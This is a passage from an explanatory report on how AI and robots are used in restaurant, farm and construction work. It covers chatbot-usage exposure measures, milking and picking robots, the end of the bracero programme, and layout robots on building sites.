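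Some workers use AI on their own initiative. *Meet a 70-year-old Home Depot store associate who uses AI* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026) describes Gene Walinski, who sells electrical supplies in Florida and consults an assistant on his own phone about once an hour to answer customers' questions. Home Depot didn't ask him to do this and hasn't tried to stop him. Allen doubts that hidden use is still a main cause of the gap between workers and firms, because executives themselves now report such high rates. But an owner who knows that a roofer looks things up with AI on a phone may still not count that as the business using AI, and this probably explains a good deal of the gap.

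Reported AI use in accommodation and food service is much higher among workers than among firms. About 8 percent of the sector's firms used AI at the end of 2025, and the following spring 30.5 percent of its workers said they used generative AI.

### Observed exposure, worked through for a restaurant manager

Surveys depend on people's memory and on what they count as AI, while records of chatbot use do not. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic published a measure called observed exposure, the share of a job's tasks that already appear in work-related use of Claude.

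They began with O\*NET's tasks and kept those that a language model could in principle speed up, according to Eloundou and colleagues' scores. A task counts as covered if it appears often enough in work-related Claude traffic. If people hand the task over completely, or a company's software sends it to Claude automatically, it gets a weight of 1. If a person works through it with Claude's help, it gets 0.5. Uncovered tasks get 0. The job's score is then an average by working time:

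observed exposure = sum of (share of working time × weight)

The restaurant manager from the earlier example works an eight-hour day. The usage column here is invented too.

| Task | Minutes | Use in Claude's work records | Weight | Minutes counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervise the dining room | 240 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Plan shifts | 60 | Assisted | 0.5 | 30 |
| Order supplies | 60 | Too rare to count | 0 | 0 |
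| Answer emails and online reviews | 60 | Automated | 1 | 60 |
| Write job adverts and training notes | 60 | Assisted | 0.5 | 30 |

The manager's observed exposure is 120 divided by 480, or 25 percent, compared with 38 percent when the same day is scored by what AI could do. If managers used Claude to edit the replies to reviews instead of leaving them to software, the figure would fall to 19 percent, even though no manager would have stopped using AI. Assistance gets half the weight of full automation because Massenkoff and McCrory wanted to find jobs at risk of displacement, and they expected full automation to threaten a job more.

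The score applies to the whole occupation, so a manager who has never opened Claude has the same 25 percent score as one who uses it all day.

Actual use is well below what the technology could do. In computing and mathematical jobs, language models could speed up 94 percent of tasks, and Claude covers 33 percent. Coverage is highest for computer programmers, at 75 percent, and is 67 percent for data entry keyers. Legal limits, missing software and the need for a person to check the result can delay use. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as a task a chatbot could do, but Anthropic has not seen anyone use Claude for it.

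### The 30 percent with no coverage

Thirty percent of US workers are in occupations with an observed exposure of zero, including cooks, bartenders, dishwashers, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. On average, the quarter of workers with the highest exposure earn 47 percent more than this group.

An exposure of zero means that none of the occupation's tasks appeared often enough to pass Anthropic's threshold, so some cooks may still use AI. The cook in the earlier example spent ten minutes a day writing allergen notes. If enough cooks used Claude for this to pass the threshold, the cook's exposure would be about 1 percent. If only a few did, it would be zero. Eleven percent of fast food and counter workers say they use generative AI, which is consistent with zero exposure because a few short questions a week are a tiny share of millions of conversations.

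The 30 percent figure is good evidence that chatbots do very little of the work in these jobs today, but much weaker evidence about how many of the workers have tried one.

### Who uses Claude, and for what

In 2026, Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, added a survey of users. The June edition linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their Claude usage. Workers in food preparation and serving, construction, and transport were under-represented among the respondents and in Claude sessions generally. People in computing and mathematical jobs made up about 30 percent of respondents but hold 4 percent of US jobs.

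The survey was not designed to represent the workforce. Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users and excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions between mid-May and early June, so a builder who asked one question a week would not have qualified. But the same sectors are also scarce in the session data, so the filter is unlikely to explain the whole shortage.

Managers were 23 percent of the respondents, but management tasks accounted for 4 percent of sessions. Anthropic attributes the gap to managers using Claude for things other than managing. When a restaurant manager asks for help with a spreadsheet or a poster, the classifier, an AI model that labels each conversation, assigns the request to the occupation that normally does that task. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot conclusively determine a user's job from their requests.

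The classifier can also label work conversations as personal. Requests for recipes are 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average, and the classifier labels more than 80 percent of conversations that produce a recipe as personal. Most of those surely come from people making dinner at home, but a chef working out a sauce for the evening menu might write much the same message without mentioning a restaurant.

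Claude's early users were highly technical, while its newest users bring tasks from lower-paid work. Survey respondents in jobs with little exposure to AI expected the share of their work that AI could do to grow as much over the next year as those in highly exposed jobs did. In Anthropic's example, a construction manager and a software engineer expected about the same gain. All of the respondents already used Claude regularly, so their answers are weak evidence of what other builders expect.

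### Microsoft's scores and OpenAI's chats

Researchers at Microsoft used about 200,000 conversations with the company's Bing Copilot chatbot to score occupations (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025, *Working with AI*). They sorted the conversations into general work activities, such as gathering information or advising people, instead of O\*NET's narrower tasks. An occupation scores highly if those activities make up much of its work and Copilot handled them well. Interpreters and translators scored highest. Roofers, cement masons and dishwashers were near the bottom, much as in Anthropic's measure.

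Restaurant hosts, however, ranked among the forty highest occupations on Microsoft's score, because much of a host's job is giving people information, and so is much of what a chatbot does. The score is built from general activities, so it has no good way to distinguish giving information from seating guests. When Bick and colleagues asked workers directly, none reported using AI to present menus. Microsoft's score is closer to a measure of what AI might help with than of how restaurant workers use it.

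OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT (Chatterji and colleagues) found that by the middle of that year, more than 70 percent of messages had nothing to do with work. The study matched some users to their occupations, which most studies of this kind cannot do. But it put clerical, service and manual workers into a single group, so cooks and payroll clerks are counted together.

Bick and colleagues compared the task data from all three companies with their own survey. The correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4, and they attribute this weak agreement to the classifiers. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations were classified as "Edit written materials or documents", yet only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that task. Most people who edit text do so as part of another task, such as preparing a site report or a bid for a roofing job. A classifier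 that has only the text cannot identify that larger task, so it assigns the generic label. The ten most common tasks account for 46 to 61 percent of use in the chat records, compared with 22 percent in the survey.

The researchers have their own measure to promote, and some disagreement would remain even if every label were right. Their survey counts people, while the companies count conversations, so in the companies' data a programmer with fifty sessions a week outweighs a café owner with one. The survey also asked about only ten tasks per occupation. But mislabelling matters a lot for manual jobs, because the little AI use there is mostly general writing and searching. When a foreman uses a chatbot for these tasks, the work is credited to editors and researchers, and the foreman's occupation still shows no AI use.

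### What the records leave out

Each company's records cover only its own products. Anthropic's data don't include a contractor's use of ChatGPT, and none of the three studies covers Google's Gemini. Anthropic's figures for business software include only traffic that comes directly to the company, so they would exclude a restaurant's phone ordering system that reaches Claude through another firm's cloud service.

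Chatbot records leave out AI built into machines, because a camera on a sprayer produces no conversation to classify. The Real-Time Population Survey has the same gap, since it asks only about generative AI and captures only the use that people are aware of. This hardly matters for an estimator or a restaurant manager, but the AI in the machine may be the only AI a tractor driver uses at work.

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI also sell the products whose use they measure. They choose the thresholds and weights, and outsiders cannot check the labels against the conversations. All three gain if customers and investors believe that AI is useful in most jobs. Readers should therefore be cautious about results such as the 86 percent of Anthropic's survey respondents who reported working faster, who were also Claude users who had chosen to answer. The finding that 30 percent of workers have no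 coverage is more believable, because a company that hopes to sell to every employer has little reason to exaggerate how many jobs its product has not reached.

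## AI and robots on farms

The Census Bureau's survey of AI use excludes farms, and records of chatbot use don't cover machinery, so the evidence on AI in farming comes mostly from US Department of Agriculture (USDA) surveys of farmers' equipment and from field trials. Most farm workers had left farming before AI arrived. *A farmer shortage is forcing more automation in agriculture* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites USDA figures showing that the number of farmers fell from 10 million in 1950 to fewer than 4 million in 2000, while productivity roughly tripled between 1948 and 2023. Tractors, combine harvesters, chemicals and better seed account for much of that change. The main opportunity for AI is in work those machines couldn't do.

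### Why machines took over grain first

All the wheat in a field ripens at about the same time, the grain is hard and dry, and the plant dies after the harvest anyway. A combine harvester can therefore cut everything in its path, beat the grain loose and blow away the chaff without recognising individual plants.

The strawberries on a plant ripen at different times over weeks or months, so it carries red and green fruit at once. A picker has to find the red ones under the leaves, pull them off without bruising them and leave the plant in good shape for the next picking a few days later. Shoppers also judge strawberries by their looks, which they don't do with the grain milled into flour.

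Growers have sometimes avoided this problem by changing the crop. Californian plant breeders developed firm tomatoes that ripen together, so that a harvester could cut the whole plant and shake off the fruit. A few bruises don't matter in tomatoes meant for ketchup, but fresh tomatoes were too delicate for those machines.

### Self-steering and driverless tractors

Self-steering is common on American crop farms and does not need AI. A satellite receiver tracks the tractor's position and a controller turns the wheels to keep it on a set line, while the driver watches from the cab. Self-steering tractors covered 5.3 percent of US corn acres in 2001 and 58 percent in 2016, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. By 2019 they covered 64.5 percent of cotton acres.

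Those figures measure land, which gives large farms more weight. By number of farms, 52 percent of midsize crop farms and 70 percent of large ones used self-steering in 2023, according to USDA data reported in WLJ's *Precision ag use increases with farm size* (2025). Small farms use it much less.

The Economic Research Service lists fewer errors, less fatigue and free time in the cab as the benefits of self-steering tractors. Farms also save some hours and fuel by not covering the same strip twice. But someone still has to sit in the tractor, so self-steering changes the driver's job without removing it.

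AI can replace a tractor's driver. In 2022 John Deere, the largest American maker of farm machinery, presented a driverless tractor for tilling. Its cameras cover every direction, and a trained model classifies what they capture as ground, sky or obstacles. When the model can't classify something, the tractor stops and sends pictures to the farmer's phone. Tilling is the easiest job to start with because there is no crop in the field to damage. A person still has to bring the tractor to the field, refuel it and deal with whatever stopped it.

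Grain farms have little labour left to save. If a large tractor tills 30 acres an hour and its driver costs $20 an hour, the driver costs about 67 cents an acre, a tiny part of the cost of growing an acre of corn. A farmer has a better reason to go driverless if no driver is available in the two weeks when the whole farm needs planting, or if the tractor can also work through the night. Self-steering tractors are common, but driverless ones are still rare.

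### Cameras that spray and weed

A conventional sprayer covers the whole field with herbicide, including the bare soil. A camera-guided sprayer has cameras along its boom, the long arm that holds the nozzles. It distinguishes weeds from crops the same way a weeding robot does, and briefly opens a nozzle only where it detects a weed. John Deere reported that its version used 59 percent less herbicide on average across about a million acres in 2024, though the reduction depends on how weedy the field is.

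The sprayer uses AI all day but saves almost no labour, because it still needs one person to drive it.

Crews still weed vegetable farms with hoes. An ordinary cultivator, a set of blades behind a tractor, clears weeds between the rows but not between plants within a row. A camera-guided cultivator moves its blades in and out of the row around each plant. Lati, Siemens and colleagues tested one in broccoli and lettuce fields in a trial published in 2016. It cut hand-weeding time by 20 to 45 percent compared with a standard cultivator where weeds were moderately or very thick, but made little difference where there were few weeds.

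A grower who saves 45 percent of the hours still needs a crew, with transport and perhaps housing, for the rest. Older machines of this type also relied largely on the crop being bigger than the weeds, which is true of transplanted lettuce but often not of crops sown as seed. Newer ones recognise the plants themselves. Carbon Robotics, an American company, sells a machine that burns weeds with lasers and advertises savings of up to 80 percent on weed control. If independent trials confirm anything close to that, weeding will probably be the first manual task in vegetable growing that AI largely takes over, because a weeding machine doesn't have to handle the crop.

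### Milking robots

Milking robots have been on sale since 1992, and the labour data on them are better than for any other farm robot. *Precision Dairy Farming, Robotic Milking, and Profitability in the United States* (McFadden and Raff, 2026) describes how the usual type works. Each cow wears a collar with a sensor and generally walks up to the stall of her own accord. If she is due for milking, the gate opens. The robot gives her some feed, washes her teats, finds them with lasers or ultrasound and attaches four cups, one after another. Sensors measure the quantity and quality of the milk from each quarter of the udder. The cups then come off, the robot disinfects the teats, and the gate opens to let her out.

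None of this requires a trained model, and the first machines worked decades before modern image recognition. Researchers use AI afterwards, applying machine learning to the sensor data to predict calving, for example.

Farms worldwide had over 35,000 milking robots in 2017, the vast majority of them in Europe. In the United States, about 1 percent of dairy farms used them in 2016 and 3 or 4 percent in 2021 (McFadden and Raff). The samples are small enough that this apparent growth could be due to chance. Farms with robots produced 6 percent of the country's milk in 2021.

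McFadden and Raff compared farms with and without robots, using USDA surveys from 2016 and 2021. The table shows labour per hundredweight (100 pounds, or about 45 kilograms) of milk. Unpaid labour is work done by operators, the people who run the farm, and their relatives. The USDA values it at roughly what farm operators earn in jobs off the farm.

| Herd | Operator hours | Hired labour | Unpaid labour |
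|---|---|---|---|
| 50–149 cows, with robots | 0.19 | $1.32 | $5.30 |
| 50–149 cows, without | 0.35 | $1.01 | $9.22 |
| 150–499 cows, with robots | 0.088 | $1.17 | $1.71 |
| 150–499 cows, without | 0.063 | $2.10 | $2.53 |
| 500 cows or more, with robots | 0.016 | $2.36 | $0.86 |
| 500 cows or more, without | 0.016 | $2.48 | $0.47 |

In the group with the smallest herds shown, the averages imply that operators spent about 41 hours a year on each cow on farms with robots and 64 on farms without. The robot farms in that group averaged 117 cows and the others 82, so the operators of a robot farm worked about 4,800 hours a year in total and the others about 5,200. The farms with robots used most of the saved time to milk more cows.

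Among farms with 150 to 499 cows, those with robots spent little more than half as much on hired labour as those without. Their operators worked more hours per hundredweight of milk, though McFadden and Raff describe robot users' hours as lower in this group too. Owners may have taken over jobs that hired milkers used to do. The data may also contain a mistake, because the same figures show 0.088 hours for herds of under 50 cows without robots, about a tenth of the figure for other small herds.

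The comparison can't separate the effect of the robots from the kind of farmer who buys them. Robot owners had newer barns and an average net worth of $5.7 million, compared with $3.4 million for the rest. In the 50–149 group they also spent 38 percent less on feed per hundredweight, and the robots are unlikely to account for all of that difference. McFadden and Raff adjusted for such differences with a statistical model and estimated that robots raise a dairy's net returns by 13 percent. They did not adjust the comparison of hours in the same way.

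Tse, Barkema and colleagues (2018) come closer to a before-and-after study by surveying 217 Canadian dairy farmers who had switched to milking robots. The farmers reported that the time they spent managing milking fell from 5.2 to 2 hours a day. These figures rely on the memories of people who had spent a lot of money on the machines. Still, a cut of about 60 percent in milking time is reasonably consistent with a cut of about a third in all dairy work, since feeding, cleaning and calving go on as before.

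Each robot milks 50 to 70 cows, costs $150,000 to $200,000 and needs $20,000 to $25,000 of maintenance a year. A farm with 117 cows would need two. If they lasted ten years, they would cost $70,000 to $90,000 a year before interest. For a herd of that size, the labour difference in the table is worth about $90,000 a year. But nearly all of it is the family's own time, which helps repay a bank loan only if somebody uses the freed hours to earn money.

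Large dairies have the most employees for robots to replace, since hired immigrant workers do virtually all the milking on US farms with more than 350 cows. Only about 3 percent of farms with over 500 cows used robots in 2021. These farms usually milk in a parlour, often a rotating one where four to six people attach the cups. A fully robotic rotating parlour needs about one person, but McFadden and Raff's contacts in the industry thought fewer than ten US dairies had such a parlour in 2024.

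Milking robots also reduce a dairy's demand for low-skilled milkers, but someone has to monitor the robots, and people trained to do that may cost more. For this reason, Choices' *Automatic Milking Systems* concludes that the net saving in labour is unclear.

### Fruit-picking robots

A picking robot photographs the plant with its cameras, and a trained model marks the ripe fruit. Software then works out where each fruit is and how to reach it without hitting a branch. An arm moves in, and a gripper, suction cup or small blade takes the fruit off. An error at any stage leaves the fruit on the plant or damages it.

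Bac, van Henten and colleagues reviewed 50 projects from three decades in *Harvesting Robots for High-value Crops* (2014). On average, the robots harvested 66 percent of the fruit they attempted, damaged 5 percent and took 33 seconds per fruit, compared with a few seconds for a person. In 2020, Arad and colleagues tested a sweet pepper robot in a commercial greenhouse. It took 24 seconds per pepper. It picked 61 percent of the peppers when the researchers had cleared leaves and neighbouring fruit out of the way, and 18 percent when they left the plants as the grower kept them.

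A robot that spends 24 seconds on each pepper makes 150 attempts an hour and, at a 61 percent success rate, picks about 90. The 39 percent it misses matter as much as its speed, because a grower won't leave them to rot. A crew has to walk the same rows afterwards and check every plant, which takes almost as long as picking it.

These results are old by the standards of AI, and image recognition has improved a great deal since. Better recognition helps robots find fruit and judge ripeness, but it helps less with picking a pepper wedged behind a stem. Companies now run picking robots in some greenhouses, strawberry fields and orchards, where growers can help by training plants so that the fruit hangs in the open. Many orchards replant only every 20 years, so they can't change their layout quickly.

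Demand for pickers shows no sign yet that robots are replacing them. American growers who can't find local workers may hire foreign ones for a season on H-2A visas, and most of that work is in crops. The government certified 398,258 H-2A positions in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 317,619 in 2021, according to an analysis for the American Farm Bureau, which lobbies for farmers (Castillo, 2026, *H-2A Program Usage Continues to Accelerate*).

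### When the United States sent its guest workers home

Farmers and machinery makers often say that worker shortages drive automation. An abrupt policy change in the 1960s makes it possible to test this claim. From 1942, the United States admitted Mexican farm workers, known as braceros, on short contracts, and by the 1950s nearly half a million came each year. President Kennedy's administration argued that the Mexican workers held down the pay of American farm workers, and in 1962 it began making braceros more expensive to hire. President Johnson's administration ended the programme on December 31, 1964.

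Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, collected records from government archives to find out how many braceros had worked in each state. In six states, including California and Texas, they had made up more than 20 percent of hired seasonal farm workers in 1955. Other states had a few, or none. If losing braceros raised wages, wages should have risen faster after 1964 in the states that lost the most. The researchers estimated:

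wage = state effect + time effect + γ × (1 if after 1964, otherwise 0) × (bracero share in 1955)

The state effect removes lasting differences between states such as Texas and Vermont. The time effect removes changes in farm wages common to all states, which earlier studies often failed to remove. γ is then the extra change in wages that went with a greater loss of braceros.

Standard theory predicts that in a state where braceros were 30 percent of the workforce, losing them would raise farm wages by about 12 percent if farmers changed nothing else, or about 3 percent if they could adjust only by buying more of the equipment they already used. The estimated effects were slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero, and the data ruled out both predictions. The number of Americans in farm jobs did not rise in the states that lost braceros. The version that Clemens and colleagues published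 in the *American Economic Review* in 2018 has the same result.

Their explanation is that growers switched methods. In a region where some farms pick by hand and others use a harvester, a few more farms would buy the harvester when workers became scarce. The farms still picking by hand would have as many workers per acre as before, so each worker would be worth the same to them and they would have no reason to raise pay. The shortage would end because growers needed fewer workers.

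Tomato growing in California fits this account well. A harvesting machine that roughly doubled output per worker had been available since the late 1950s, but few growers bought it. Adoption jumped immediately after the braceros left. It did not jump in Ohio, which had not depended on braceros. Cotton and sugar beet farms in the affected states also seem to have mechanised faster.

Growers had no comparable machine for other crops, such as strawberries, lettuce, asparagus, citrus and melons, so they grew less. Clemens and colleagues tracked the output of six such crops and found large and lasting falls in five of them, relative to states that had used fewer braceros.

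The evidence counts against two other explanations that would undermine the study. Unauthorised Mexican workers do not seem to have replaced the braceros and so prevented a shortage. Over 99.5 percent of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 were on record as having gone home, and border arrests did not rise much in the next few years. Nor do growers seem to have let the programme die because they already had machines, since members of Congress from the states that used the most braceros supported it to the end. The evidence on machines is weaker than the evidence on wages because it rests on a few crops, and the researchers call it suggestive.

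Results for single crops are more mixed. *Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response* (2017), a Working Immigrants blog post, summarises Donald Wise's doctoral study of winter melons in California. Wise estimated that production fell by 23 percent, wages rose by 67 percent and the number of American workers rose two and a half times, while total employment fell by 22 percent. This doesn't necessarily contradict a zero effect on average. Melon growers had no harvesting machine, and in the model of Clemens and colleagues, wages for such a crop can rise until growers switch to another one. In Michigan, according to the same post, growers of pickling cucumbers planted less in 1965 and 1966, then recovered as they adopted a mechanical harvester.

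A labour shortage may also lead engineers to invent machines. San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, used a computer program to match patents to crops and found a sharp rise in patents for the crops that had relied most on braceros, especially for labour-intensive tasks. Farm land values suggest that these machines did not make up for the profit that owners lost when they could no longer employ braceros.

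### Are today's shortages having the same effect?

Rogelberg cites a USDA finding that 56 percent of farmers reported a labor shortage, and an estimate of 2.4 million vacant farm jobs in 2024. The second figure probably counts all the seasonal jobs that farms need to fill in a year. It can't be the number vacant at one time, because it is larger than the whole hired farm workforce.

Unlike the 1964 policy, which took workers away, current policy lets growers bring in more. The H-2A programme has no annual limit, and at almost 400,000 positions it is approaching the size of the bracero programme. By Castillo's count, certifications in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year were 16.9 percent higher than a year earlier. But growers requested 99,600 positions for April to June, slightly fewer than the 101,573 a year earlier, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *H-2A Temporary Agricultural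 Program* (2026). American applicants filled 182 of the nearly 415,000 jobs that growers advertised through the programme in 2025.

The rising cost of guest workers should encourage growers to buy machines. Employers must pay these workers at least a government rate meant to protect the wages of American farm workers. The national average rate reached $17.74 an hour in 2025, nearly 18 percent more than in 2022, according to RFD-TV's *Rising H-2A Wage Rates Pressure Farm Labor Costs*. Employers also pay for housing and transport. The American Farm Bureau's *H-2A Use Reaches a Record, Delays Mean More than Ever* estimates that a delayed worker costs a farm another $300 to $400 a day.

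In October 2025, the Labor Department changed how it calculates the rate, which lowered pay by between $1.12 and $3.18 an hour depending on the state and saved employers $2.46 billion a year, according to DTN (2025), a farm news service. That is about $6,600 for each of roughly 371,000 workers. A picking robot that would have broken even under the old rates now has to be cheaper or faster to do so. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled the new method unlawful. The lower rates remain in force until the department issues new ones, but the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) has warned employers that they may owe back pay from September. Growers therefore have to decide whether to order machines that will last ten years without knowing what workers will cost next year.

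The Ag Information Network of the West's *Technology Decisions and H-2A Continues to Grow* (2026) attributes California farmers' search for labour-saving technology to rising labour costs and low crop prices. But low prices also leave these farmers with less money to buy machines.

Dairies are the nearest modern equivalent of the tomato growers. They can rarely use H-2A visas, which are for seasonal or temporary jobs, because cows need milking every day. They also have milking robots that work. If labour shortages cause automation anywhere in American farming today, they should do so in dairies, and McFadden and Raff expect robots to spread among herds of many hundreds of cows. For strawberries and lettuce, the bracero record suggests smaller harvests and more imports until somebody sells a picker as good as the tomato harvester was in 1964.

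Repeating the 1960s study for the 2020s will be difficult. The USDA announced in August 2025 that it would end its Farm Labor Survey, which the Economic Policy Institute calls the most reliable source on farm workers' earnings. That leaves 2024 as the last full year of data.

New machines also create a shortage of people to repair them. Matthew Larsgaard, who heads an association of equipment dealers based in North Dakota, told Rogelberg that finding and keeping qualified diesel technicians has been dealers' biggest problem for 20 years. Broken machines pile up at planting and harvest, when delays do farmers the most harm. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects jobs for farm equipment mechanics to grow by 11 percent, or only about 4,500 jobs, between 2023 and 2033. The economist Alejandro Gutierrez-Li of North Carolina State University argues that farm machines complement workers rather than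 replace them altogether. His argument fits self-steering and the smaller dairies better than the tomato harvester, which farmers bought so they could manage with fewer pickers.

### Farm advice by phone

Most of the world's farmers work a few acres in poorer countries and will not buy any of these machines soon, though many have a phone. Governments send advisers to farms, but one adviser may serve thousands of families, so a chatbot that answers questions in a local language could reach people who have never had any advice.

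Farmer.Chat, from the non-profit Digital Green, is one of the better documented examples. A farmer types or speaks a question in a messaging app. The system searches a library of approved material, such as crop guides and transcripts of training videos, and a language model writes an answer from what it finds. This reduces the risk that the model invents a pesticide dose, though the system can still pick the wrong passage or misunderstand a dialect. Singh and colleagues (2024) reported that more than 15,000 farmers in Kenya, India, Ethiopia and Nigeria had used it and that it had answered over 300,000 questions. These figures are evidence of demand but don't measure whether farmers harvested more.

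The strongest trial evidence comes from simpler services that predate language models. *Realizing the potential of digital development* (Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach, 2019) combined trials in sub-Saharan Africa and India that sent farmers advice by text message or recorded call. The odds that a farmer used the recommended inputs, such as fertiliser or lime, rose by 22 percent. Yields rose by about 4 percent, or 60 kilograms on a plot that yields 1,500 kilograms of maize. That is a good return for a service that costs very little per farmer, but a small change in the farmer's work.

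A chatbot ought to do better than a standard text message, because a farmer can ask about the yellow leaves in her own field and send a photograph. Trials that measure harvests are needed to show whether it does. Chatbots also share a limit with text messages, since a farmer who learns that her maize needs nitrogen still has to find the money for fertiliser and spread it by hand.

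## AI and robots on building sites

Construction firms use AI mainly in the office, for estimates, bids and paperwork. On site, the most widespread AI tools and robots measure, mark and photograph, while people still do nearly all of the lifting, fixing and finishing. The worker survey in FRED shows that generative AI use has grown across the industry but not in the building trades.

### Estimates, bids and schedules

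A contractor's price for a job starts with a take-off. An estimator goes through the drawings, measures everything the building needs, such as metres of wall and numbers of doors, and multiplies each quantity by the cost of materials and labour. Newer software does much of the measuring. A trained image model finds the walls and doors on the drawing and counts them, and the estimator corrects the result. (The 2023 exposure scores assumed that AI could not do this.)

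The estimator's check is worth paying for because profits are thin. A builder who bids $2 million with a 5 percent profit margin expects to earn $100,000. If the software misses $60,000 of drywall, the builder loses more than half of that profit because the client won't pay the difference.

Language models can pull the requirements out of a long tender document, draft answers from a firm's old bids and find the clause on who pays for a delay. Scheduling programs take a list of tasks, with their lengths and which must come before others, and search for a new sequence when a delivery is late. Engineers also use AI to check designs, but most firms use narrow tools for single jobs, according to Deloitte's *Engineering and Construction Industry Outlook* (2026). The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025) describes an AI agent at Bechtel, one of the largest American builders, that helps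 to plan work packages, the bundles of drawings, materials and instructions that a crew needs for one piece of work.

Chatbots are also well suited to safety paperwork. A foreman can dictate the day's hazards and get back a tidy form or a short briefing in Spanish, but someone still has to walk the site to spot dangers such as uncovered holes.

### Who answered the surveys

In November and December 2025, the Associated General Contractors of America (AGC), a trade association of commercial builders, asked its members about AI. According to AGC's *Dampened Expectations* (2026), 45 percent of firms used it for office and administrative work, 23 percent for estimating, 20 percent for design or planning before construction, and 16 percent for recruitment, training and other staff matters. The report's headline figure of 61 percent, up from 44 percent a year earlier, combines firms that use AI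 with firms that only plan to invest more in it.

Most of the 951 respondents were much larger than the average American construction establishment, which has about nine employees. Only 17 percent had fewer than 20 employees, and 41 percent had at least 100. A two-person roofing firm is unlikely to belong to AGC. This probably explains much of the gap between AGC's 45 percent and the Census Bureau's figure for construction, which is below the national rate of 25 percent.

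AGC asked about AI again in July and August 2026, with the training body NCCER, and 1,830 people answered at least part of the survey. In AGC's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), 67 percent expect AI to matter most in their own firms for estimating and bidding, 66 percent for reviewing documents and contracts, and 62 percent for scheduling. These figures don't show how many firms use AI for those tasks now. They fit the firms' hiring problems, since 72 percent of firms with openings for estimators found them hard to fill.

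Software companies run most of the other surveys. ServiceTitan, which sells software to contractors, surveyed more than 1,000 leaders of specialty firms for its 2026 report. ForConstructionPros reports that 24 percent of them used AI for estimating and 22 percent for managing bids, and that the share who saw measurable results had risen from 17 to 38 percent in a year. The estimating figure is close to AGC's 23 percent, so about a quarter is a fair guess for larger and better organised firms. Bluebeam, another software company, found that 27 percent of 1,000 architects, engineers and builders around the world used AI in their operations.

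A high percentage can also come from a small number of responses. Construction Executive's *New Survey Reveals Overwhelmingly Optimistic Results on the Use of AI* (2026) reports that 87 percent of contractors believe AI will have a meaningful impact on construction. It says the survey went to over 6,000 companies. *AI for Contractors* (2026), by the construction data company Dodge, gives the number of contractors surveyed as 235. If the two describe the same survey, about 4 percent of the companies replied, and those with strong views on AI were the most likely to do so.

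Small firms are better represented in Britain, where the Federation of Master Builders and the Chartered Institute of Building (CIOB) survey the trade every six months. CIOB's *Builders embrace AI as pressures mount across construction* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, 57 percent of firms were using AI more than they had a year earlier and 22 percent weren't using it at all. Any increase counts, so the 57 percent could include a firm that went from no chatbot questions to two a month.

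Some staff use AI without their employer's approval. The law firm Jones Walker surveyed 125 US construction executives in 2026, and *Contractors worry about 'shadow AI' use by employees* (Thibault, 2026) describes their concern that staff paste bid and schedule data into unapproved AI tools. A contractor's unit prices would be very useful to a rival. Few firms seem to have cut staff. *AI reshapes construction teams more often than it cuts jobs* (Loria, 2026) reports a Berkeley Research Group survey in which AI had not led to significant cuts.

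### How many contractors use robots

BuiltWorlds (2026), a network for firms interested in construction technology, reports that 79 percent of contractors in its survey used robots on site "to some degree" in 2026, up from 29 percent in 2025. *2026 Equipment & Robotics* (BuiltWorlds, 2026) gives a more detailed breakdown, in which only 16 percent used robots regularly across projects, 19 percent used them selectively and 32 percent had only tried one out. These groups add up to 67 percent, so the 79 percent apparently includes firms that were still looking into robots.

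About a third of these contractors had moved beyond pilots, but none called robots a standard part of its work. The main uses were marking out floors (45 percent) and scanning what has been built (35 percent), and no other use exceeded 6 percent. More contractors gave accuracy as their main reason for using robots (39 percent) than lower cost (16 percent).

### Robots that mark out floors

Before an inside wall goes up, two workers mark its position on the concrete by measuring from a printed drawing, snapping chalk lines and checking them. Drywall installers, plumbers, electricians and duct fitters often do their marking separately on the same floor. A layout robot, a wheeled printer about the size of a suitcase, can print every trade's lines and labels from one digital file. It relies more on precise measurement than on AI, using a laser instrument on a tripod to track its position.

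The fullest comparison of robotic and manual layout is a 2025 case study of an eight-storey medical building in Los Angeles, published in the journal *Construction Robotics* and summarised in Dusty Robotics' *How Many Labor Hours Does Construction Layout Take?* (2026). Dusty makes the robot, and both Dusty and the builder, DPR Construction, supplied data to the researchers. Layout with the robot took 824 labour hours, 68 percent less than the estimated 2,500 by hand. Bending and kneeling fell from about 89 percent of the process to about 1 percent. The study did not count injuries.

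The 2,500 hours are modeled from the contractors' estimates, because nobody laid out the building twice. The share of manual hours lost to redoing work, 6.42 percent, is also an estimate, based on what a drywall crew, a project manager and a mechanical subcontractor thought was usual. The robot's own record is more solid but less favorable than the headline result. Working days fell by only 18 percent, because weather and other trades held the robot up. It ran for six hours or more on only 48 percent of its days. Workers marked about 1 percent of each floor by hand because materials were in the way.

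The robot also created work for engineers, who spent 204 extra hours preparing a single file in which no pipe ran through another trade's wall. Dusty says the 824 hours include that time, so about a quarter of the remaining labour was desk work. If the robot had marked only the drywall, the saving would have been 56 percent.

Caputo, Ammar and Johnson (2024), in *Assessment of Traditional and Robotic Approaches to Interior Construction Layout*, compared manual layout with an HP layout robot in a side-by-side test at Virginia Tech. Each method marked the same plan three times in a controlled indoor area of 9.17 square metres. The last row of the table assumes that one person runs the robot, while the manual method needs two.

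| Average of three trials (minutes:seconds) | By hand | HP robot |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | 8:08 | 15:28 |
| Marking | 26:59 | 23:29 |
| Robot idle | – | 0:19 |
| Total | 35:07 | 39:16 |
| Worker-minutes | 70 | 39 |

The robot marked faster than the manual crew but took nearly twice as long to set up. If set-up time stays the same and marking time grows with floor area, the robot would finish first on any floor larger than about 20 square metres. It already saved 31 worker-minutes in the small room. At the $22.29 an hour the researchers give for a construction labourer in Virginia, that time is worth about $11.50, less than HP's $19.74 fee for the same area. Repeated prints of the same plan also differed by up to 6.35 millimetres, the full tolerance allowed for the manual crew.

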